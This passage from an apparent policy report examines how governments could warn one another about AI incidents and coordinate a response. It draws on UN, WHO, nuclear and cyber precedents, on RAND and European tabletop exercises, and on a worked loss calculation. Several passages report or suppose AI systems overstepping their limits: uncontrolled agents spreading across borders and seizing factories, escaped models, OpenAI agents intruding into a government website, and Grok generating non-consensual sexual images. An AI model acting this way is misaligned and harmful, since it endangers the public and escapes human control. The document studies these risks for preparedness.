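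Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that their next meeting would advance the wider dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes also describes the channel as covering incidents with "each country's" models, which could be hard to apply. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If someone in Brazil modified one of those models and lost control of it, it is unclear whether it would still count as China's model, or whether China would know about the incident.

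Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent afterwards announced an agreement on a different problem: humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how that would work. By 5 December neither government had announced that the incident channel was open. The leaders may meet again later in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

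Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline was far more specific. It listed the cities along the telegraph cable's route and made each government responsible for keeping its end working continuously and delivering messages promptly to its leader. The hotline opened 71 days after the two sides signed. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the White House announced the AI channel. The comparison is a little unfair, because the superpowers had just been through the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline was simpler to build.

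The lack of an agreed reply time is a practical problem. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. An AI channel could fail in the same way if governments made a political choice each time about whether to answer. The Geneva meeting suggests that it could also fail by connecting a technical expert to a diplomat who has no authority over a data centre.

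It is also unclear whether the channel covers mistakes by people who rely on AI. In spring 2026 the US nearly intercepted a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report again, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped, but only if Washington believed the answer. American and Chinese security experts have proposed a separate military hotline for cases where one side could mistake an AI accident for an attack. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

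In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than the talks could deliver. They wanted regular technical exchanges, perhaps with a promise to make contact between meetings if something urgent happened. The governments have so far published something close to that promise. The White House does not seem to want much more. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

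### Cyber contact points and police networks

Other governments have older channels for cyber incidents. The broadest is the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and well over a hundred states have done so. The UN periodically checks that the contacts respond. If a Kenyan official finds that an attack is coming from servers in Peru, the directory can save the official hours of searching for the right Peruvian office.

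The UN directory is only a list of contacts. States join it voluntarily, and a state that receives a message has no deadline for acting on it. National computer emergency response teams, which handle cyberattacks, also warn one another directly, and their members often know their counterparts personally. For a country with a well-connected team, this is likely to be faster than using the UN directory.

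Police have a stronger arrangement under the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, which obliges each member to keep a contact point available at all times. The contact must be able to help immediately with investigations, for example by having a company preserve data it might otherwise delete. About eighty states have joined, including the United States, but not China or Russia.

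The newer *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2024) would create a similar network. China and Russia have signed it, so it could eventually connect countries that the Budapest network leaves out. It needs forty ratifications to take effect and was still far short of that number in early 2026.

Both police networks exist mainly to answer requests for evidence. The Budapest Convention allows a state to send information to another without being asked, but does not require it. The networks' usefulness also depends on treating the attack as a crime. That is easy when a gang is behind it, and police can open a case against persons unknown while the cause is still uncertain. If an AI system turns out to be acting on its own, there may be no offender in the legal sense, but preserving the servers' logs in the first hours would be just as useful.

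### The network of AI safety institutes

The government bodies that know most about AI have an international network, but it may not be the right channel for AI warnings. Ten of them, from places including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better describes its work. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, its mission is to share research and develop good practice in testing advanced models.

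Emergencies require different arrangements from model testing. The institutes run joint tests over weeks or months to find out, for example, whether different laboratories get the same results for the same agent. The network has no duty officer who must answer at night, and China is not a member. An institute generally cannot order a company to shut down a server.

Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare breach only when the news reached the Prime Minister's office, which suggests that governments do not think to contact the institutes first. The institutes could still help soon after an alarm, when somebody has to judge whether an odd program is an AI agent, which model it runs on and what that model can do. A police contact point would probably not know. The people handling the incident would need an institute's contact details, and the institute would need someone available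 at any hour.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and kept their methods secret. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

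The American government briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. On 2 December, before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards.

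The warning followed existing relationships. Two companies told their own government, which told a close intelligence partner. None of the AI incident laws described above seems to have required these warnings, since discovering a weakness is not an incident until someone suffers harm or an attack. It is unclear how many other governments were briefed privately, although people almost everywhere rely on the same kinds of cryptography.

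Secrecy was better justified here than in the Medicare case, because a detailed warning would have told attackers where to look. But governments did not need the details to act. Advice to move to the newer standards sooner is useful even to someone who does not know what is wrong with the old ones. A government could similarly warn others about a spreading agent by asking them to close a certain port or watch for certain traffic, without revealing how it learned of the agent. The cryptography case was easier in that a replacement already existed.

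### The nuclear precedent

The closest model for a duty to warn other countries is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

The duty applies to accidents at covered facilities or activities, including those run by private companies, that have released radioactive material or are likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that could matter for another country's safety. After such an accident, the state must "forthwith" notify the countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's nature, time and place.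 Each state must also have a contact point that is always available.

The convention applies once a release is likely, even if no one has been hurt. That makes it much more useful as an early warning than a law like SB 53, which usually requires a report only after someone is injured. The convention also makes the state pass on the reports that national regulators require from plant operators, a step that AI laws leave out.

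The duty to notify has gaps, though. States must report "forthwith", with no deadline in hours, whereas international health rules give them 24 hours to report certain outbreaks. The state where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter to other countries. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily. A state that fails to report faces no penalty.

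That last gap became visible in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium and no state reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source. The levels in Europe were harmless, but the case suggests that a state can ignore the convention with few consequences.

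A similar agreement on AI would have further problems. Wind direction roughly predicts which countries a radioactive cloud will reach, but an agent could attack a server in any country next, so a state might have to warn all of them. Nuclear plants are also large, few and registered, whereas a government may not know that somebody on its territory is running a dangerous agent. The weapons exception would also be harder to define, because military and civilian AI often use the same models.

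### Why states and companies keep quiet

A company that reports an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it, damage its own reputation, or reveal confidential work to competitors. Even a careful warning can cost others money. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the December cryptography announcement, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), although the companies had named no algorithm.

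States have some of the same worries and others of their own. Reporting that an agent has broken into a ministry reveals that the ministry was easy to break into, and may also reveal how an intelligence service found out. If a leading American model escaped, warning Beijing could mean telling a rival that valuable weights were loose on the internet. A government might also fear that others would take its warning as an admission that it was responsible for the attack.

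Aviation has dealt with the liability problem better than most fields. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, so it would not have protected OpenAI over an intrusion into a government website. It would better suit near misses such as the failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

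International aviation rules also require the country where an airliner crashes to promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. The rules say the investigation that follows is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. States have accepted this partly because they all fly one another's aircraft. They increasingly use one another's AI models too, but do not yet seem to see AI accidents as a shared problem to the same degree.

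Cybersecurity has narrower protections. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over threat information they share under its rules, although Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. Response teams colour-code their warnings to show how widely recipients may share them, from named individuals only to the whole world. SB 53 also limits disclosure by keeping incident reports out of California's public records, which may make companies more candid with the state but does not help victims in other countries.

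A 2021 report by a UN group of experts on state behaviour in cyberspace partly addresses governments' fear of admitting fault. It says that a state can acknowledge a warning about an attack from its territory without agreeing that the warning is correct. Adding a similar understanding to the US-China channel, that *sending* a warning does not admit fault, would take little effort.

Governments also have less reason to stay silent if others will find out anyway. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident after Sweden detected it, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' activity on the German wiki after outside researchers published their findings. Better independent monitoring might therefore produce earlier warnings even without a new legal duty. Some governments, however, will keep denying what their neighbours have already measured, as in the ruthenium case.

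## Why do multilateral bodies rarely act within days?

Once a warning has crossed a border, governments still have to agree on a response. They usually do this through a multilateral body, an organisation or forum in which many states make decisions together. Such bodies can meet within hours, and the UN Security Council once passed a resolution on the day of an invasion. But they are usually much slower, for four reasons. Sometimes no body is responsible for the problem. The members may not consent, or they may dispute the facts. Most bodies also have few staff, little money and no equipment that could stop a threat, so even a quick decision may change little.

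### No body has the job

Most international organisations cover a single subject. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with disease, the IAEA with nuclear energy, and the International Telecommunication Union with radio frequencies and technical standards. None of them has authority over an AI agent copying itself from one country's servers to another's. In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance, but the panel assesses evidence and the meeting is for discussion.

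In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect no single AI body to emerge, because the problems and countries' interests vary too much. They foresee a collection of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the rest. They argue that small groups of like-minded countries could move faster than the whole UN, but that some tasks may go undone because nobody would direct the institutions as a whole. In an emergency, officials could also lose time working out which institution to call.

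In 2021 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, tried to fill this kind of gap by proposing an "emergency platform", which would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others when a crisis hit many countries and many parts of life at once. As a March 2023 policy brief described it, governments would agree in advance that the secretary-general could convene the platform for a limited period when a shock was large enough. The brief's examples included large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so a spreading AI agent could have qualified.

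Some governments disliked the idea of letting the secretary-general decide what counted as an emergency. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members promised a stronger response to "complex global shocks" but did not grant the standing authority Guterres had asked for. The loss is probably modest, because although the platform would have provided an obvious place at the UN to handle an AI emergency and brought people together sooner, it would not have obliged participants to act.

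### How the Security Council decides

The Security Council is less likely to lack a mandate, because it can decide for itself what threatens international peace. It has treated terrorism as such a threat, and it did the same with an Ebola epidemic in 2014. A large enough AI attack could presumably count too.

The UN Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a decision on anything more than procedure needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain.

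The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and no other international body has comparable ones. The Council must first find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, or authorise force. UN members have a legal duty to carry out its decisions. The Charter's 1945 list of measures short of force includes cutting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would presumably cover internet links. In principle, the Council could order every country to shut down servers running a dangerous agent, and could order the others to disconnect any country that refused.

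To use those powers, the members have to agree on a text, and a dispute over a single word can delay it. In negotiations over Gaza, some members wanted a "ceasefire" and others a "cessation of hostilities", according to Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024). Members would probably dispute the wording of a resolution on an AI threat too, since "rogue AI" suggests an accident and "cyberattack" suggests a culprit.

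A permanent member might veto the text because the threat had started on its own territory, because it wanted to protect a friendly state that was sheltering the threat, or because it feared for its AI industry. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through international agreements. The paper was written in March, before the two countries agreed on their incident channel, but a channel for warnings requires much less of either country than an inspection would.

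### When the General Assembly steps in

Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, which pass with nine votes. One such decision is to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote and none has a veto.

This route dates from the Korean War. In June 1950 the Council was able to respond to North Korea's attack on the same day because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could block further action. That November the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under it, the Assembly can take up a matter and recommend joint measures, including the use of force against an aggressor, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from doing its job. Nine Council members or a majority of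 all UN members can request an emergency session, which can open within 24 hours.

Governments used this route after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia vetoed a Council resolution the next day. On 27 February the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, with Russia voting against. On 2 March, six days after the invasion, 141 states voted there to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not comply, and the vote placed it under no new legal obligation because the Assembly can only recommend measures.

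A recommendation from the Assembly is sometimes enough. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France vetoed the Council's attempts to stop an attack on Egypt that they were about to join. The Assembly took over, and on 4 November it asked the secretary-general to plan a UN force. The first troops landed in Egypt 11 days later. Other countries had volunteered them, Egypt had agreed to receive them, and the United States was pressing Britain and France to stop. In an AI emergency, an Assembly vote could help willing countries organise shutdowns on their own territory, but it could not make an unwilling country take part.

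### Fast and slow resolutions

The Council has not always been slow. The table lists its first resolution on each of four emergencies. For the two diseases, the delay runs from the day WHO declared an international emergency.

| Emergency | First resolution | Delay | Main request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 2 August 1990 | Same day | Iraqi withdrawal | Iraq stayed until an American-led coalition drove it out in February 1991 |
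| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 12 September 2001 | 1 day | Help in bringing those responsible to justice | Binding duties for all states on 28 September |
| Ebola in West Africa | 18 September 2014 | 41 days | More aid and fewer travel restrictions | Aid grew, though large American help had been announced two days earlier |
| Covid-19 | 1 July 2020 | 153 days | A pause of at least 90 days in armed conflicts | Most wars continued |

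In 1990 and 2001, nobody doubted that the attack had happened or that the Council was responsible for such matters, and no permanent member was accused. The first resolutions were also easy to support because they condemned the attacks and required little of the governments voting for them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire during the Covid-19 pandemic on 23 March 2020, but the Security Council took 100 days to back it. The main obstacle was a dispute between the United States and China over whether the resolution should mention the World Health Organization (WHO). President Trump accused WHO of being too deferential to Beijing, and the final version left it out.

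Agreement among the permanent members seems to explain the Security Council's different responses better than the type of emergency does, though a handful of well-known cases cannot settle the matter. The Council acted quickly when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was just as plain an attack, but it led to a veto within two days. In 2014, the Council was not quick to respond to the Ebola epidemic, but it unanimously called it a threat to international peace, and the permanent members were not fighting over who was to blame.

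The Security Council could respond to an AI threat quickly or slowly, depending on the source. If a criminal gang's AI agent were attacking both American and Chinese hospitals, the Council might act quickly, as it did in 2001. If the agent had escaped from an American company, or ran on a Chinese open-weight model, the Council would probably be slow to act, as it was over Covid-19.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that a severe crisis could break the deadlock, because it shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. The response to the September 2001 attacks fits this argument, but they treat the response to Covid-19, a far larger crisis, as a cautionary tale. Their more successful examples include the nuclear safety rules adopted after Chernobyl and the banking rules adopted after the 2007–08 financial crisis. Governments took months or years to agree on these rules, so they mainly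 helped to prepare for the next disaster.

### What a resolution changes

Even the fastest resolution in the table, which demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait on the day of the invasion, did not end the emergency quickly. The Council imposed sanctions four days later and authorised force in late November, and the fighting ended 210 days after the first resolution. The Covid-19 resolution had even less effect. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war on 27 September 2020, 88 days after the Council had asked for a worldwide pause in fighting.

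The most useful precedent for a distributed threat is probably the Council's second resolution after the September 11 attacks. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks, it legally required every state to freeze terrorists' money and deny them shelter. Governments then had to pass laws and instruct their banks, and the Council gave them 90 days to report on progress. A resolution on a spreading agent would also depend on each government instructing the companies that run its data centres.

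### Covid-19 and the disputed facts

WHO had a clear mandate to respond to Covid-19, but uncertainty about the facts slowed it down. On 31 December 2019, its office in China picked up a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. For the next three weeks it was unclear how easily the virus passed between people, and China did not confirm that it did until 20 January 2020. The outside experts who advise WHO's director-general met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Some thought it was too early, partly because the rules offered no intermediate level of alarm.

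The experts met again on 30 January, 30 days after the first report. That day the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a "public health emergency of international concern", then the highest alert under WHO's rules.

WHO's members later asked for an independent review. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, published its report, *COVID-19*, in May 2021. It found that the declaration had taken too long. The panel thought WHO could have made it on 22 January, eight days before it did, according to Daily Sabah's *World had chance to prevent COVID-19 disaster, expert panel says*.

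Governments wasted far more time than that after the declaration. The Irish Times' *WHO and global leaders could have averted Covid calamity, experts say* reports that the panel called February 2020 a "lost month" and criticized the wealthy countries of Europe and North America most strongly. Many governments had not grasped that the declaration was WHO's "loudest possible alarm", and they took serious action only after case numbers had risen dramatically. WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after declaring the emergency.

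The panel had the benefit of hindsight, especially in judging 22 January, when the experts had little data from outside China. The lost month is harder to excuse. An earlier alarm would have helped mainly if governments had already decided how they would respond, and most had not.

The panel did not single out China or Tedros for blame. Lawrence Gostin, a health law specialist at Georgetown University, called this a weakness, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). But a body that depends on its members for information has reason to avoid accusing them. In an AI emergency, an international body might for the same reason be vague about where an agent came from, even if it had a good idea of the source.

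### The new health rules and who stands outside them

WHO's members have since amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. The changes, adopted in June 2024, took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name a national authority responsible for the rules. They also set up new funding arrangements and a committee of member states to track how countries apply the rules.

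*Update from the World Health Organization*, by two WHO officials, Shideed and Barragán Montes, counts 184 of the 197 parties as bound by the changes. The remaining 13 were Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Iran, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, Slovakia and the United States. Canada has since joined, and older versions of the rules still require the other 12 to report outbreaks.

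Participation is so wide partly because the amendments to the International Health Regulations became binding on most countries unless they objected by 19 July 2025. The United States objected the day before the deadline. The US Department of Health and Human Services said in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amended rules would give WHO the power to order global lockdowns and travel restrictions.

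The WHO director-general's recommendations in an emergency remain non-binding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The American government still rejected these fairly mild rules because it feared, apparently wrongly, that an international body would be able to give it orders. It would probably fight much harder against a treaty that let such a body shut down American data centres.

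Negotiations over vaccines have been slower still. WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines made from them. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now hope to finish it by May 2027, more than seven years after the first reports from Wuhan. Declarations of principle are easier to agree on. In October 2026, only three countries voted against one on pandemic preparedness in the General Assembly, according to Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026).

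### Ebola in 2026: a fast alarm without the means

WHO was much quicker in May 2026. On 5 May it heard of an unknown and often fatal illness in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Standard Ebola tests came back negative, and on 15 May a national laboratory identified a rarer species, the Bundibugyo virus (WHO, 2026). Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, 12 days after the alert and two days after the laboratory result.

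Tedros declared the emergency before convening the expert committee, which no director-general had previously done, according to WHO (2026). The committee agreed with the decision when it met two days later. The older rules seem to have allowed this too, so the memory of Covid-19 may explain the speed better than the amendments do.

Congo and Uganda made it easier by announcing their cases themselves, and Tedros consulted both health ministers. If an affected government disputes that there is an emergency, the director-general has to get the committee's view before declaring one. An equivalent rule for AI would work well if the country where an agent was running wanted help, but badly if it denied there was a problem.

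The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. On 20 May there were 51 confirmed cases in Congo. By 2 December there were 12,550, and 6,209 people had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up about 80% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%.

The virus had no approved vaccine, and it had been circulating for weeks before anyone identified it. Fighting in Ituri also kept health workers away from patients, and Cullinan (2026) reports in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* that WHO considers armed conflict one of the main obstacles to stopping the disease. WHO cannot end the fighting. Its funding was also limited, with only $3.9 million released from its own emergency fund in the first days. The declaration may still have saved lives by getting other countries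 to prepare. Uganda, for example, postponed a religious celebration that can attract two million people, though that decision was up to its government, not WHO.

An international body would have even fewer resources against a spreading AI agent than WHO has in an outbreak, when it can at least send doctors and protective equipment. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and spending cuts are making this worse. AI companies hold most of the relevant records and skills, and only they or their governments can switch off the servers. Central banks acted together within days in the 2008 financial crisis partly because each already controlled the money it was offering.

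### Grok and the regulators who acted separately

Countries could each act alone rather than wait for multilateral bodies, as happened in early 2026 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. It was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, including images of children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

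Governments reacted in many different ways within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities later raided the Paris offices of X, the social network where Grok was posting the images. India demanded reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop.

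Just Security judges that the global response to Grok failed. It says xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could keep making them. On this view, stopping Grok would have required effective multilateral coordination.

The verdict is too harsh, because regulators acting separately changed a worldwide service faster than the Security Council agreed on wording on Covid-19. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed on 11 January, and Britain opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, only two or three weeks after the surge began, X announced that Grok's account on the network would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, for users everywhere. X also said it would add further blocks in countries where such images were illegal.

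The change was incomplete, and reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok after the announcement. Two or three weeks was also a long time when Grok was producing thousands of images an hour. If regulators had made one joint demand in the first few days, they might have got a better result sooner. But they might instead have spent those days negotiating the demand, while Indonesia waited for countries with looser laws to agree.

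Just Security blames missing diplomatic channels rather than a lack of political will. That seems doubtful, because the images were public, so regulators did not need a special channel to learn about them. The countries had different laws and disagreed about how far to go. Faster communication would not have removed those differences, though it might have helped regulators coordinate the timing of their demands.

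Grok was also unusually easy for regulators to act against. xAI could change the service everywhere from one place, and X had users, offices and income in many of the countries that were complaining, which gave each regulator some leverage over the company. If an agent were running on hijacked machines with no company behind it, blocking it in Indonesia would not stop the copies in Brazil.

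## How can governments choose a response before they know who is attacking?

Governments can start with no-regret measures, which are steps worth taking whoever or whatever is behind the attack, such as disconnecting infected machines. These steps give governments more time but may not end the attack. Eventually, a government has to decide whether to treat another state as an enemy or a partner. Regulators knew which company ran Grok, but a government under attack may have to make this decision months before it can establish who is responsible.

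### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The clearest study of this choice is *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, but only one of the 12 in the third was.

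The game began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, so the players could only guess at their goals.

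The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

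China's help was desirable whether terrorists or a rogue AI were responsible, so the most urgent question is whether Beijing ordered the attack. That may be easier to answer than exactly who did it. Intelligence about decisions in Beijing could help even if investigators had made no progress with the infected machines.

The two responses may be slightly more compatible than the players thought. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put American forces on high alert while his brother negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador. But a private negotiation needs only a few people. To hunt a rogue agent together, engineers in both countries would have to share details of their infected networks, and few governments would do that with a country that was mobilising against them.

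RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise only four times, and made small changes to the scenario between runs. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later exercise in the same series, about an AI-designed virus, that RAND ran ten times with 119 participants. The Robot Insurgency players advised only an American president. No team played China, so the exercise couldn't test whether China would refuse to help or suspect a trap. The script also guaranteed an answer after a week, so no group had to cope with an attack that stayed unexplained. The exercise is good evidence of how American officials and analysts see the problem, but much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would unfold.

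### Exercises outside the United States

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes newer games in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared.

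The scenario identified the attackers as criminals, but the officials still lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They also found international negotiations too slow and debated whether to share intelligence with only a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Identifying the attacker evidently removes only some of the delay. Each country played separately, so nobody had to negotiate with a real foreign team.

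Players from several countries worked together in a NATO exercise that FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described in June. Some took part in Poland and others joined from home. They struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and ministries often failed to align their messages. These players were allies with long experience of working together, so coordinating with Beijing would presumably be harder.

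Players at an exercise in Singapore in October 2025 were less concerned with naming the attacker than RAND's players were. Huang (2026) reports in *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* that they prioritized containing the attack and maintaining public confidence. They treated attribution as a policy choice with legal and diplomatic consequences, and worried that attackers might plant misleading clues. The scenarios probably explain much of the difference. The Singapore game began with a breach at one company and grew into disruption of essential services, whereas RAND's players had to consider war with China.

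### The choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows how the choice of response depends on the evidence about who is attacking. It assumes that the attacker is either a rival state or a rogue AI, and it uses the invented losses below, which are in arbitrary units.

| Response | Loss if the rival attacked | Loss if a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the rival | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with the rival | 70 | 10 |
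| Take no-regret measures only | 45 | 45 |

Mobilising against an innocent rival is the worst outcome, because it could start a war while the agent keeps spreading. Cooperating with a guilty rival also does harm by giving it time and information.

If *p* is the probability that the rival attacked, the expected loss is 100 − 80*p* from mobilising and 10 + 60*p* from cooperating. The loss from no-regret measures is 45 either way, so they are the best choice when *p* is between about 0.58 (35/60) and 0.69 (55/80). The government should cooperate when *p* is below that range and mobilise when it is above. On these figures, a government should cooperate even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to have attacked, because mobilising by mistake would be so damaging.

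The range is narrow partly because the no-regret measures have a high cost. If better preparation cut that cost from 45 to 30, the measures would be the best choice between about 0.33 and 0.88. If it rose above about 48.6, they would never be the best choice on their own, though a government could still combine them with another response.

Suppose the government puts the probability that the rival is guilty at 0.64. The expected loss is then 48.8 from mobilising, 48.4 from cooperating and 45 from no-regret measures, so no-regret measures are best. If the government could learn the truth immediately, it would mobilise against a guilty rival and lose 20, or cooperate against a rogue AI and lose 10. Its expected loss would be 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 10 = 16.4, which is 28.6, or nearly two-thirds, lower than with no-regret measures.

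Waiting for certainty also gives the attack time to do more damage. If it does 4 extra units of damage a day, the harm from waiting exceeds the benefit of certainty after about seven days. A quick answer can be valuable even if it is sometimes wrong. An investigation that identified the right attacker 80% of the time, whoever the attacker was, would be worth about 15.7 units, more than half the value of certainty. If it took two days, it would leave the government better off than a perfect answer after a week.

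Real governments would know these losses less precisely and might disagree about them. A country close to the rival might fear a war more than the United States did, and so need stronger evidence before it joined a mobilisation. Allies could therefore reasonably choose different responses to the same evidence.

### How long attribution has taken

The RAND script's "about a week" was optimistic. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, finds that most public attributions come within four months of an attack's start, but some take 50 months or more. These figures include security companies' reports and hackers' claims of responsibility, which can appear much sooner than official accusations. Joint attributions by states are "exceptionally rare".

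EuRepoC also finds that the average delay is falling. Some of that decline may not be real, because the average does not yet include recent attacks that will take years to attribute.

| Attack | Start or discovery | Official public attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company | 7 May 2021 | FBI named the DarkSide gang, 10 May 2021 | 3 days |
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | United States blamed North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
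| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 days |
| Norwegian dam | April 2025 | Norway's security police blamed pro-Russian hackers, August 2025 | About 4 months |
| WannaCry worm | 12 May 2017 | United States blamed North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 days |
| NotPetya malware | 27 June 2017 | Britain and the United States blamed Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
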